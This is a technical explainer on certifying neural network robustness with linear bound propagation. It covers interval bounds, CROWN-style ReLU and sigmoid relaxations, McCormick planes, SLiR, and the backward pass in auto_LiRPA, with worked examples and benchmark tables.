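# Automatic linear bound propagation for certifying neural networks, and the limits of its scaling

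## What it means to certify a neural network

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. A network alternates linear operations (weighted sums of the previous layer's values) with simple nonlinear ones. The most common nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training fits the weights to a finite set of examples, which does not guarantee how the network will behave on other inputs. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image classifier can change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to see. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

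Most practical verification tools use bound propagation, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls the dominant approach. It computes provable limits on the network's values, layer by layer. Linear bound propagation, a more precise form, encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and carries these through the network to bound the output.

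### Specifications and margins

The specification is the statement to be proved. It consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in the set.

A classifier that sorts images into ten classes computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest. Let x₀ be an image whose correct class is c. The images whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε form the ball of radius ε around x₀ in the ℓ∞ norm (geometrically it is a cube, but researchers call it a ball). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change at once, each becoming lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The network is robust at x₀ if it assigns class c to every image in the ball.

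Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, turn this into a question about numbers. For each wrong class j, define the margin

margin_j(x) = score_c(x) − score_j(x).

The network is robust around an image when the minimum of every margin over the ball is positive. With ten classes, this gives nine minimisation problems per image. A provable lower bound on each minimum is enough to certify robustness if every bound is positive, so fast methods compute these bounds instead of solving the problems exactly.

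Specifications can also apply to networks that don't process images. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, with the lowest score marking the preferred one. One specification required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

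### What testing leaves open

Earlier certification work on the same family of systems had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faulty behaviour, because the networks take continuous inputs and the tests cover finitely many points. An attack is a more targeted test, an algorithm that searches the ball for a misclassified image, usually by following the network's gradient. Finding one proves the specification false, but if the search fails, a better attack may still succeed. This has happened often. Wong and Kolter recall that other researchers broke many of the defences presented at one machine learning conference before its review period had ended.

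Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Attacks give an upper bound on it. Suppose the network still classifies 70 of 100 test images correctly under attack. No correct proof can cover the other 30, so verified accuracy is at most 70%. If a verifier proves 55 of these 70 images robust, the other 15 are undecided. A stronger attack may cause the network to misclassify them, or a tighter proof may show that they are robust.

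A verifier is sound if it never declares a false statement proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every instance. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", but it can run faster, and its certificates can still be trusted as long as it is sound.

### Why fast methods must sometimes fail

A ReLU network is hard to certify only because of its ReLUs. If the sign of each ReLU's input is fixed, the network becomes a linear function. Finding its minimum over the inputs consistent with those signs is then a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Many ReLUs have inputs that keep the same sign throughout the allowed region. The rest, whose inputs can take either sign, are called unstable neurons, and k of them give up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs.

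Katz and colleagues gave a formal reason to expect no general shortcut. They considered the following problem: given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, does any input satisfy all of them? Their claim was that this problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The proof translates 3-SAT, the task of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, into a network:

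- Each Boolean variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- The output adds up the clauses, so with n clauses it equals n exactly when all of them hold.

A fast test of whether the output can reach n would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

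However, a network accepts any real number, and an input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added a few ReLUs meant to confine each input to the neighbourhood of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes this check. They substituted ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and with this and a second repair the theorem stands. It also holds for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time once the number of ReLUs is bounded, which agrees with the count of 2ᵏ combinations.

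Certification is the corresponding question of whether all inputs meet the condition, and it is coNP-complete. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved both results for networks only four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1, so limiting the width does not make either problem easy if the network may be deep.

Unless P = NP, a sound verifier that always runs in polynomial time must return "unknown" for some true specifications. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer, measured by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). They proved that, again unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an estimate of this size within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of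 neurons.

These are worst-case theorems about networks built to encode logic puzzles, and trained networks may well be easier to verify. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but Katz and colleagues often found that fixing about a tenth of the ReLUs determined all the others. Their complete verifier still needed about 110 hours in total to prove the "clear of conflict" specification for 41 networks, and it timed out on four more.

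### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the sound method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, from the input to the output.

Let each input xᵢ of a linear layer lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, and consider one output y = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Where the weight wᵢ is positive, the term wᵢxᵢ is smallest at lᵢ. Where it is negative, the term is smallest at uᵢ. Write W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. For the whole layer this gives

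lower bound of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper bound of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) say in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that propagating intervals through a network takes time of the same order as evaluating the network once.

Each of these steps is exact for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently, but after the first layer the inputs are no longer independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a minimal example in which x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], y₁ = x₁ + x₂, and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval bounds use only the fact that y₁ and y₂ each lie in [−2, 2], so the bound on their sum is [−4, 4], which is twice as wide as necessary, and such errors compound in deep networks.

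### An example network

An appendix by Xu and colleagues contains a network small enough to work out by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no constant terms. The allowed region is the ball of radius 2 around the point (0, 1), so x₁ lies in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]. A case analysis gives the last column of the table.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
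| a₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ | [−5, 7] | [−5, 7] |
| a₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂ | [−10, 18] | [−10, 18] |
| r₁ = ReLU(a₁) | [0, 7] | [0, 7] |
| r₂ = ReLU(a₂) | [0, 18] | [0, 18] |
| b₁ = 4r₁ − 2r₂ | [−36, 28] | [−36, 22] |
| b₂ = 2r₁ + r₂ | [0, 32] | [0, 20] |
| f = −2 ReLU(b₁) + ReLU(b₂) | [−56, 32] | [−33, 18.86] |

Three of the four ReLUs are unstable, those of a₁, a₂ and b₁. The value b₂ is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing, and two cases remain for the output:

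- If b₁ ≤ 0, then f = 2r₁ + r₂, which is at least 0.
- If b₁ > 0, then f = −6r₁ + 5r₂, and r₁ must be positive.

The minimum must come from the second case. If a₂ ≤ 0 in that case, then r₂ = 0 and f = −6a₁. Here x₂ ≤ 0.75x₁, so x₂ is at most 1.5, a₁ is at most 5.5, and f is at least −33. If a₂ > 0, then f = −27x₁ + 14x₂ with x₂ > 0.75x₁, so f exceeds −16.5x₁, which is also at least −33. The input (2, 1.5) attains this value, with r₁ = 5.5, r₂ = 0, b₁ = 22 and b₂ = 11. Similar reasoning gives a maximum of 132/7, or about 18.86, at (6/7, 3).

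The specification "f > −50 for every allowed input" is true by a wide margin, but the interval bound is −56, so a verifier that uses only intervals returns "unknown". Testing can err in the opposite direction, by overestimating the minimum. The value of f is 6 at the centre of the region and 2, 18, −18 and −12 at its four corners. The minimum is below −20 and lies on an edge between two corners, so someone who tested only these five points might wrongly conclude that f never falls below −20.

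The intervals for the first hidden layer are exact. The error begins when the computation treats r₁ and r₂ as independent. r₁ = 7 occurs only at (2, 3), where r₂ = 6, and r₂ = 18 occurs only at (−2, 3), where r₁ = 0. But the upper bound of 32 combines r₁ = 7 with r₂ = 18, and the lower bound combines r₁ = 7 with r₂ = 0. Treating r₁ and r₂ as independent but computing everything after them exactly gives an output range of [−42, 32]. This accounts for all of the error at the upper end and 9 of the 23 units at the lower end. The other 14 units come from treating b₁ and b₂ as independent in the next layer. The lower bound of −56 requires b₁ = 28 and b₂ = 0, although r₁ = 7 already raises b₂ to 14.

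### Where the linear methods came from

The obvious remedy is to bound each neuron by linear functions of earlier values instead of constants, so that terms two neurons share can cancel. Several groups developed versions of this idea within about two years.

Wong and Kolter approached certification through optimisation. They replaced each unstable ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph, a triangle, so that minimising a margin became a linear programme. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would still take too long. But each linear programme has a dual, a companion problem whose admissible solutions all give valid lower bounds on the original. They showed that a single backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients in training, produces such a solution. With these bounds they trained a classifier of handwritten digits whose error provably stays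 below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

Weng and colleagues obtained similar bounds without the dual. Their method, Fast-Lin, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and substitutes these layer by layer. On small networks its certified radii came within a factor of two to three of the exact ones, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than the verifier of Katz and colleagues. Zhang, Weng and colleagues, much the same team, then introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN lets the lower and upper lines have different slopes, chosen for each neuron, and also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Its certified radii were up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. Singh and colleagues published a closely related method, DeepPoly, in a programming-languages journal in 2019. They framed the bounds as an "abstract domain",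 a concept from software analysis.

Xu and colleagues describe these as independent discoveries of similar algorithms, which is a fair summary, though CROWN builds explicitly on Fast-Lin. The early versions also required someone to derive the bounds by hand and write the code for each type of architecture. Wong and Kolter's implementation handled feed-forward and residual networks with ReLUs, while the original CROWN code handled only plain feed-forward ones. Recurrent networks, graph networks and Transformers each needed another paper with its own derivation. Xu and colleagues compare this to the years before automatic differentiation, when researchers derived the gradients of every new model by hand. Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically from the network's computation graph.

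## Linear bounds for single operations

Linear bound propagation handles a network one operation at a time. Researchers call the pair of linear functions that encloses a nonlinear operation a relaxation. The pair only has to hold on the interval [l, u] that the operation's input can reach. If z is the input and σ the operation, the requirement is

α_L z + β_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ α_U z + β_U for every z in [l, u].

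The numbers l and u are the intermediate bounds, which a verifier has to compute before it can relax the operation. It can compute them with intervals or with linear bounds on the earlier layers, which are usually tighter. Every relaxation is better when l and u are close together, because most functions are nearly straight on a narrow interval and two lines can enclose them more closely than on a wide one.

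Weighted sums are already linear and need no relaxation. In auto_LiRPA, each other type of operation has its own rule, which Xu and colleagues call an "oracle". The same algorithm combines all the rules, so supporting a new operation only requires a new rule.

### ReLU

The interval [l, u] puts a ReLU into one of three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns its input, and both lines are z.
- If u ≤ 0, it returns zero, and both lines are 0.
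- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the bounds are αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line for an unstable neuron is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Because the ReLU is convex, this chord lies on or below every other linear upper bound on [l, u]. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since a negative slope would put it above the ReLU for negative z and a slope greater than 1 would put it above the ReLU for positive z.

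The chord and the ReLU's own graph enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and area |l|u/2. In the example network, a₁ lies in [−5, 7], so the area is 17.5. The chord is (7/12)(a₁ + 5), which allows an output as high as 2.92 at a₁ = 0, where the true output is 0. If the interval were half as wide, [−2.5, 3.5], the area would be a quarter as large. On [0, 7], the relaxation would be exact.

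### Which lower slope to use

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. CROWN instead uses slope 1 if u is at least |l|, and slope 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because it minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For a lower line with slope α, that area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α and therefore smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. For a₁, the area is 12.5 with slope 1, 24.5 with slope 0 and 17.5 with Fast-Lin's slope.

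The best slope for the lower line depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, so a small area between the line and the ReLU does not guarantee a good bound on the output. Suppose z lies in [−5, 7]. If the output is ReLU(z), slope 0 gives the exact minimum of 0, while slope 1 gives −5. Slope 1 is better if the output is ReLU(z) − z, whose minimum is also 0, because it gives that minimum exactly while slope 0 gives −7. As *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out, every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a tightest lower line, since none of them lies above another on the whole interval.

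CROWN's rule can produce a looser bound from a tighter input interval. If a verifier narrows the interval for z from [−5, 7] to [−5, 4], the rule switches from slope 1 to slope 0, and the lower bound on ReLU(z) − z falls from 0 to −4.

CROWN with slope 0 is never looser than interval bound propagation. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that interval bound propagation is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are constants. For an unstable ReLU these constants are 0 and u. Keeping the lower line at 0 and replacing the constant u with the chord can only tighten the relaxation, because the chord never rises above u. The proof fails for slope 1 because the lower line drops to l at the left end of the interval, below the constant 0.

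The difference can be very large in practice. Lyu and colleagues tested a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, whose training had used interval bounds. They allowed each pixel to change by 8 of its 255 brightness steps, and measured the share of 100 test images that each method failed to certify:

| Method | CROWN's slope rule | Slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for the hidden layers, CROWN for the last | 85.66% | 70.01% |
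| Linear bounds carried forward layer by layer | 100% | 70.05% |

Intervals alone failed on 70.10%. With CROWN's rule, the forward method produced an average lower bound on the margin of about −246,000, compared with 2.1 for intervals. The full CROWN method needed more memory than the graphics card had, so the experiment does not include it. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to the training, which had adjusted the weights to work well with constant lines. On an ordinarily trained classifier of handwritten digits, CROWN's rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0.

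No fixed rule for choosing α is best for every network. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can also treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient ascent.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are S-shaped, curving upwards (convex) for negative inputs and downwards (concave) for positive ones. If [l, u] lies entirely on the positive side, the chord between the endpoints is a lower bound on the function, and a tangent at any point of the interval is an upper bound. On the negative side, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower one.

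An interval that contains zero needs more care. The upper line then starts at the left endpoint (l, σ(l)) and touches the curve at a point d ≥ 0, where the line and the curve have the same slope:

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

This equation has no closed-form solution, so Zhang and colleagues find d by binary search. If d is greater than u, the upper line is the chord instead. The lower line is the mirror image, starting at the right endpoint and tangent to the curve at some d ≤ 0.

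A binary search brackets d between two numbers and must return the larger one for the upper bound to be sound. The tangent at a point slightly to the right of d is a valid upper bound because it passes above the curve's left endpoint, whereas a tangent taken slightly to the left of d passes below that endpoint.

For tanh on [−1, 2], the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and has slope 0.82, and the lower line touches it at about −0.77 and has slope 0.58. At z = 2 the upper line is at 1.69, although tanh never exceeds 1. Even the constant upper bound from interval propagation, 0.96, is much tighter there.

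### Exponential and reciprocal

The exponential is convex everywhere, so its chord is the upper line and any tangent is a valid lower line. The tangent at t is eᵗ(z − t + 1), which is negative for z < t − 1, although the exponential is always positive. If the network later divides by the result, the verifier should choose t < l + 1 to keep the lower line positive on the whole interval.

The reciprocal 1/z is convex for positive z. With 0 < l ≤ u and any t in the interval,

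2/t − z/t² ≤ 1/z ≤ (l + u − z)/(lu).

If [l, u] contains zero, 1/z has no finite bounds there, and the verifier cannot prove anything about the quotient.

For any smooth function, the chord's error is at most (u − l)²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative on the interval. Halving the interval reduces this bound by at least a factor of four. The effect is stronger for the exponential because its second derivative also grows, so the chord's maximum error is 1.5 on [0, 2] and 22.4 on [0, 4]. The interval's position can matter as much as its width. For 1/z, the chord's maximum error is 0.09 on [1, 2] and 4.9 on [0.1, 1.1].

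A verifier can also shorten an interval by splitting it and relaxing each part separately. A ReLU split at zero is exactly linear on each side. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended splitting to curved functions, which still need relaxing on each part. They chose the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both parts, and found that the midpoint is often not the best choice.

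### Products

Some networks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. The differences x − l_x, u_x − x, y − l_y and u_y − y are never negative, so neither is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out gives two lower and two upper bounds, known as the McCormick planes:

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y
xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y
xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y
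xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y.

For the product xy with x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3], the lower planes are x − y + 1 and 3x + 2y − 6, and the upper planes are 3x − y + 3 and x + 2y − 2. At the centre, (0.5, 2), the product is 1, both lower planes give −0.5, and both upper planes give 2.5.

Linear bound propagation can use only one lower and one upper plane for each product. At the corner (2, 3), where the product is 6, the lower plane 3x + 2y − 6 is exact, but the lower plane x − y + 1 gives 0. This error of 6 is the product of the interval widths, 3 and 2, and the largest error a McCormick plane can have on this box. Halving both widths would reduce the largest error to 1.5.

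Shi and colleagues measure the tightness of a two-input relaxation by the volume between its planes. The two lower planes are equally tight by this measure, because integration gives the same volume between each of them and the true product. Any weighted average of the two is also sound, so the weight is another parameter the verifier can adjust, like the slope α of a ReLU.

### Max pooling

Max pooling replaces a small window of values with the largest one. Each value in the window is a valid lower bound on the maximum, and the one with the highest l is a natural choice. If that l is at least as large as every other value's u, the maximum always equals this value and the relaxation is exact.

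Because the maximum is convex, a linear function that is at least as large as the maximum at every corner of the box of allowed values is an upper bound everywhere inside the box. For a two-by-two window, the box has 16 corners to check. The simplest sound upper bound is a constant, the largest u.

Alternatively, a verifier can reuse the ReLU rule, because max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If x lies in [0, 4] and y in [1, 3], then x − y lies in [−3, 3], and the ReLU's chord gives max(x, y) ≤ x/2 + y/2 + 1.5. At (4, 3) this bound is 5, while the true maximum is 4. The plane x/4 + 3 is also a sound upper bound and is exact at three of the four corners, including (4, 3). At the fourth corner, (0, 1), the true maximum is 1, and the plane gives 3 while the ReLU bound gives 2. Here too, the better choice depends on what the later layers compute.

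### Softmax and the cost of composition

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Classifiers use softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and Transformers use it inside their attention layers. A verifier can bound softmax without a special rule by relaxing each exponential, adding the results, relaxing the reciprocal of the sum, and then relaxing the product of that reciprocal with exp(zᵢ).

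Suppose two scores each lie in [−1, 1]. The true range of p₁ is then [0.12, 0.88]. Interval arithmetic bounds the exponentials within [0.37, 2.72], their sum within [0.74, 5.44] and the reciprocal of the sum within [0.18, 1.36], which gives an upper bound of 3.69 on p₁. Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence between the numerator and the denominator. But even with the best tangents and planes, the rules above reduce the upper bound only to about 2.5, although p₁ can never exceed 1.

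The cause is the same as in the example network. The upper bound of 3.69 combines a large exp(z₁) in the numerator with a small exp(z₁) in the denominator, although both are the same quantity and must have the same value. The errors also accumulate, because a loose bound on the sum widens the interval on which the verifier relaxes the reciprocal, which then widens the interval for the product.

Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by exp(z₁) gives p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)). Each score now appears only once, so plain intervals give the exact range, [0.12, 0.88]. Two formulas for the same function can therefore give very different bounds, and an automatic tool bounds whichever one the programmer wrote.

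### Shifting a line until it is sound

For a function with no rule of its own, the alternative to composition has been to derive a relaxation by hand. Many recent networks use activation functions such as GELU and Swish, for which this is laborious. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, propose a general method, SLiR, that starts from the slope. For any slope m, the line mz + b is a sound upper bound on f over [l, u] if

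b = max over z in [l, u] of (f(z) − mz).

This is the smallest shift that lifts the line above the whole graph. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the lower line.

The maximum can only occur at l, at u or at a point where f′(z) = m. Many functions have a formula for these points. For tanh, f′(z) = 1 − tanh²(z), so the points are z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). On [−1, 2] with m = 0.5, the four candidates are −1, 2 and ±0.88. The largest value of tanh(z) − 0.5z among them is 0.27 and the smallest is −0.27, so the lines 0.5z + 0.27 and 0.5z − 0.27 enclose the curve, up to rounding.

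GELU and Swish have no such formula. For these, SLiR first approximates the function by a chain of short straight segments and shifts each segment until it provably lies on the correct side of the function. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how steep the function can be. This limit confines the function to a region between two sampled points, and the algorithm adds samples until the region is small enough. SLiR constructs these segments only once. Afterwards, it finds the shift for a new slope by checking only the ends of the segments, which is fast enough to repeat at every step of a gradient-based search for better slopes.

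Every slope gives a sound line, but many are useless because another line is better almost everywhere on the interval. Kern and colleagues therefore search only slopes that occur on the boundary of the graph's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the graph. For the lower line of an unstable ReLU, these slopes span the familiar range from 0 to 1. For other functions the range can be much narrower, and in one of their examples it is 0.057 to 0.125.

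The table compares SLiR with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises its slopes by gradient ascent. It shows how many images out of 100 each method certified on networks for handwritten digits, with a perturbation of 8/255. The third column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on how many any method could certify.

| Activation | Definition | Attack found nothing | α-CROWN | SLiR |
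|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | z · Φ(z), with Φ the normal distribution function | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish | z · sigmoid(z) | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish | z · tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)) | 92 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT | z · tanh(z) | 95 | 9 | 86 |
| AtanSq | arctan(z)² − z | 88 | 3 | 25 |
| LogLog | 1 − exp(−eᶻ) | 85 | numerical failure | 32 |

The gap is smallest for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-made rule. α-CROWN also has hand-made rules for sigmoid and tanh, which were tested on two other digit networks. Both methods certified 33 images on the sigmoid network, and SLiR certified 21 to α-CROWN's 20 on the tanh network. SLiR took about 56% longer for sigmoid and 38% longer for tanh. For functions such as Mish, α-CROWN composes the bounds from elementary operations, which is also slow because it makes the network deeper. It took 16,172 seconds on the Mish network, compared with 6,213 for SLiR.

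Most of SLiR's advantage seems to come from relaxing each function as a whole. Its initial lines certified 63 images for Mish and 81 for LiSHT before any optimisation for the specific image. SOL, an earlier method that computes one fixed relaxation per neuron, certified 76 images for Swish, as many as SLiR did after optimisation.

The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation of 1/255. For GELU, SLiR certified 21 of the 60 images for which the attack had failed, and for LiSHT, neither SLiR nor α-CROWN certified any. Optimising the slopes added at most two certified images per CIFAR-10 network, compared with up to nine per digit network. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' intervals may have been wider in the digit networks, which would have left a larger range of slopes to choose from.

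## Propagating linear bounds through a computation graph

A relaxation encloses a single operation. To bound a whole network, a verifier has to combine the relaxations until the bounds on the output depend only on the input. The order in which it combines them affects the tightness of the output bounds and the running time.

### The network as a graph

A computation graph represents a function as elementary operations, called nodes, connected by arrows. An arrow from node j to node i means that i uses the value of j, which makes j a predecessor of i and i a successor of j. The arrows never form a loop. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the complete verifier α,β-CROWN, uses f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 as a small example. Its graph has the input x followed by four operations: multiplication by 2, subtraction of 1, the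 ReLU and addition of 3.

A node's value can be a vector, so a layer of a thousand neurons may be one node. Nodes without predecessors hold either the input or fixed numbers such as the weights. We write hᵢ for the value of node i and h_o for the value of the output node.

### The backward pass

Backward mode starts at the output and works towards the input. For every node i it stores a coefficient matrix Aᵢ, with one row for each output and one column for each number in hᵢ. It also stores a constant d. Throughout the computation these satisfy

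h_o ≥ Σ Aᵢhᵢ + d for every allowed input.

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Set A_o to the identity matrix, and set d and all other coefficients to zero. The inequality then only states that h_o ≥ h_o.
2. Choose a node i whose successors are all finished, and replace the term Aᵢhᵢ with a lower bound that is linear in the values of i's predecessors.
3. Add the new coefficients to the predecessors' matrices and the new constant to d, and set Aᵢ to zero.
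4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only input nodes have nonzero coefficients.

For a weighted sum hᵢ = Whⱼ + c, step 2 is plain substitution. The term Aᵢhᵢ becomes AᵢWhⱼ + Aᵢc, with no loss of precision. For a nonlinear operation σ, the algorithm uses the relaxation α_L z + β_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ α_U z + β_U, and the sign of each coefficient determines which side it needs. A positive coefficient takes the lower line. A negative coefficient takes the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Write A⁺ and A⁻ for the positive and negative parts of A. The update for hᵢ = σ(hⱼ) is then

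Aⱼ ← Aⱼ + Aᵢ⁺ diag(α_L) + Aᵢ⁻ diag(α_U)
d ← d + Aᵢ⁺β_L + Aᵢ⁻β_U,

where diag(α) is a diagonal matrix with one slope per neuron. A product of two nodes works in the same way, except that its plane has a slope for each factor, so both predecessors receive coefficients. The upper bound on h_o comes from a second set of matrices, with the lower and upper lines exchanged.

Propagating bounds backward closely resembles backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients. Both start at the output and multiply by the weights layer by layer. Backpropagation uses the derivative of each nonlinear operation at one particular input, whereas bound propagation uses the slopes of linear bounds that hold over the whole region. If every ReLU is stable, the network is linear on the region and its coefficients are its gradient, so the two calculations give the same numbers.

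For classifiers, a verifier usually needs bounds on the margins. It can get them by replacing the identity matrix in step 1 with a specification matrix C, whose rows each have a 1 for the correct class and a −1 for one of the other classes. The resulting bounds are usually tighter than those found by bounding two scores separately and subtracting, because contributions that both scores share can cancel before the algorithm relaxes anything.

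### Branches that meet

In a plain feed-forward network, each layer passes its output only to the next layer. A residual network also has skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers and add it to the output of a later one, so a node can have several successors.

In the earlier example of ReLU(z) − z, with z in [−5, 7], the node z has two successors, the ReLU and the subtraction. Processing the subtraction gives the ReLU a coefficient of 1 and z a coefficient of −1. Processing the ReLU with a lower slope of 1 then adds 1 to the coefficient of z, which brings it to 0. The lower bound on the output is therefore 0, and the chord gives an upper bound of 5. Both bounds are exact. Interval arithmetic treats the two branches as independent and gives [−7, 12].

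The algorithm must wait for both contributions before it processes z. Suppose z is the result of an earlier nonlinear operation. If the algorithm passed the −1 backward first and the 1 afterwards, it would use that operation's upper line for one and its lower line for the other, and the gap between the lines would loosen the bound. If it adds the two contributions first, the coefficient is 0 and the relaxation doesn't affect the bound. Waiting also saves time, because the algorithm processes each node only once, even though a chain of 20 residual blocks contains 2²⁰ (more than a million) paths from input to output.

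To process each node only after all its successors, auto_LiRPA first walks backward from the output and counts each node's successors, ignoring any that do not influence the output. Whenever it finishes a successor, it reduces the node's count by one, and it adds the node to the queue when the count reaches zero. LeCates and Wu (2026) use the same scheme in their C++ implementation, Luna, described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. They write that a simple reverse topological order would not guarantee correct results where branches meet. This seems mistaken, since such an order by definition lists every node after all its successors.

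If a node sent its constant back along every branch, the constant would be counted several times once the branches merged. Luna avoids this by attaching the constant to the first predecessor only, while the algorithm of Xu and colleagues adds it directly to the single total d.

### Why the bound is sound

The proof by Xu and colleagues uses the inequality h_o ≥ Σ Aᵢhᵢ + d. It holds at the start because both sides are equal. Each step replaces one term on the right with an expression that is no larger for any allowed input, so the inequality remains true.

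We still need to show that the algorithm ends with only input terms. We leave out any nodes that do not influence the output and number the rest so that each has a higher number than its predecessors. The output node has the highest number, and the algorithm processes it first. If the algorithm processes every node from i upwards exactly once, this includes all successors of node i − 1, so the count for node i − 1 reaches zero exactly once and the algorithm processes it exactly once too. By induction, this holds for every operation in the graph. After the algorithm processes a node, its coefficients stay at zero because only its successors could add to them, and the algorithm has already processed them all.

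The proof requires every relaxation to be valid, which requires valid intermediate bounds. A verifier can obtain these by running the same algorithm on part of the graph, with an intermediate node as the output. This recursion ends at the input, where the specification supplies the bounds. The proof assumes exact arithmetic but does not depend on how tight the relaxations are, so a badly chosen slope can loosen the final bounds without making them false.

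### From a linear bound to a number

The backward pass ends with a linear function a·x + b that is never larger than the output. The last step, concretization, finds this function's minimum over the allowed inputs. For a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, the minimum is a⁺·l + a⁻·u + b, by the same reasoning as in interval bound propagation.

For an ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀, write x = x₀ + δ, where the ℓp norm of δ is at most ε. Only the term a·δ varies. Hölder's inequality gives

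|a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

so the linear function is never less than

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q.

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. For 1 < p < ∞ and a ≠ 0, the perturbation δᵢ = −ε sign(aᵢ) (|aᵢ|/‖a‖_q)^(q−1) has norm ε and reaches this value, so the formula gives the exact minimum. It is also exact in the two limiting cases, p = 1 and p = ∞:

| Limit on the change | Dual norm of a | Worst perturbation |
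|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: each input changes by at most ε | Sum of the absolute coefficients | Every input moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient |
| ℓ2: the change has Euclidean length at most ε | Euclidean length of a | The input moves a distance ε in the direction of −a |
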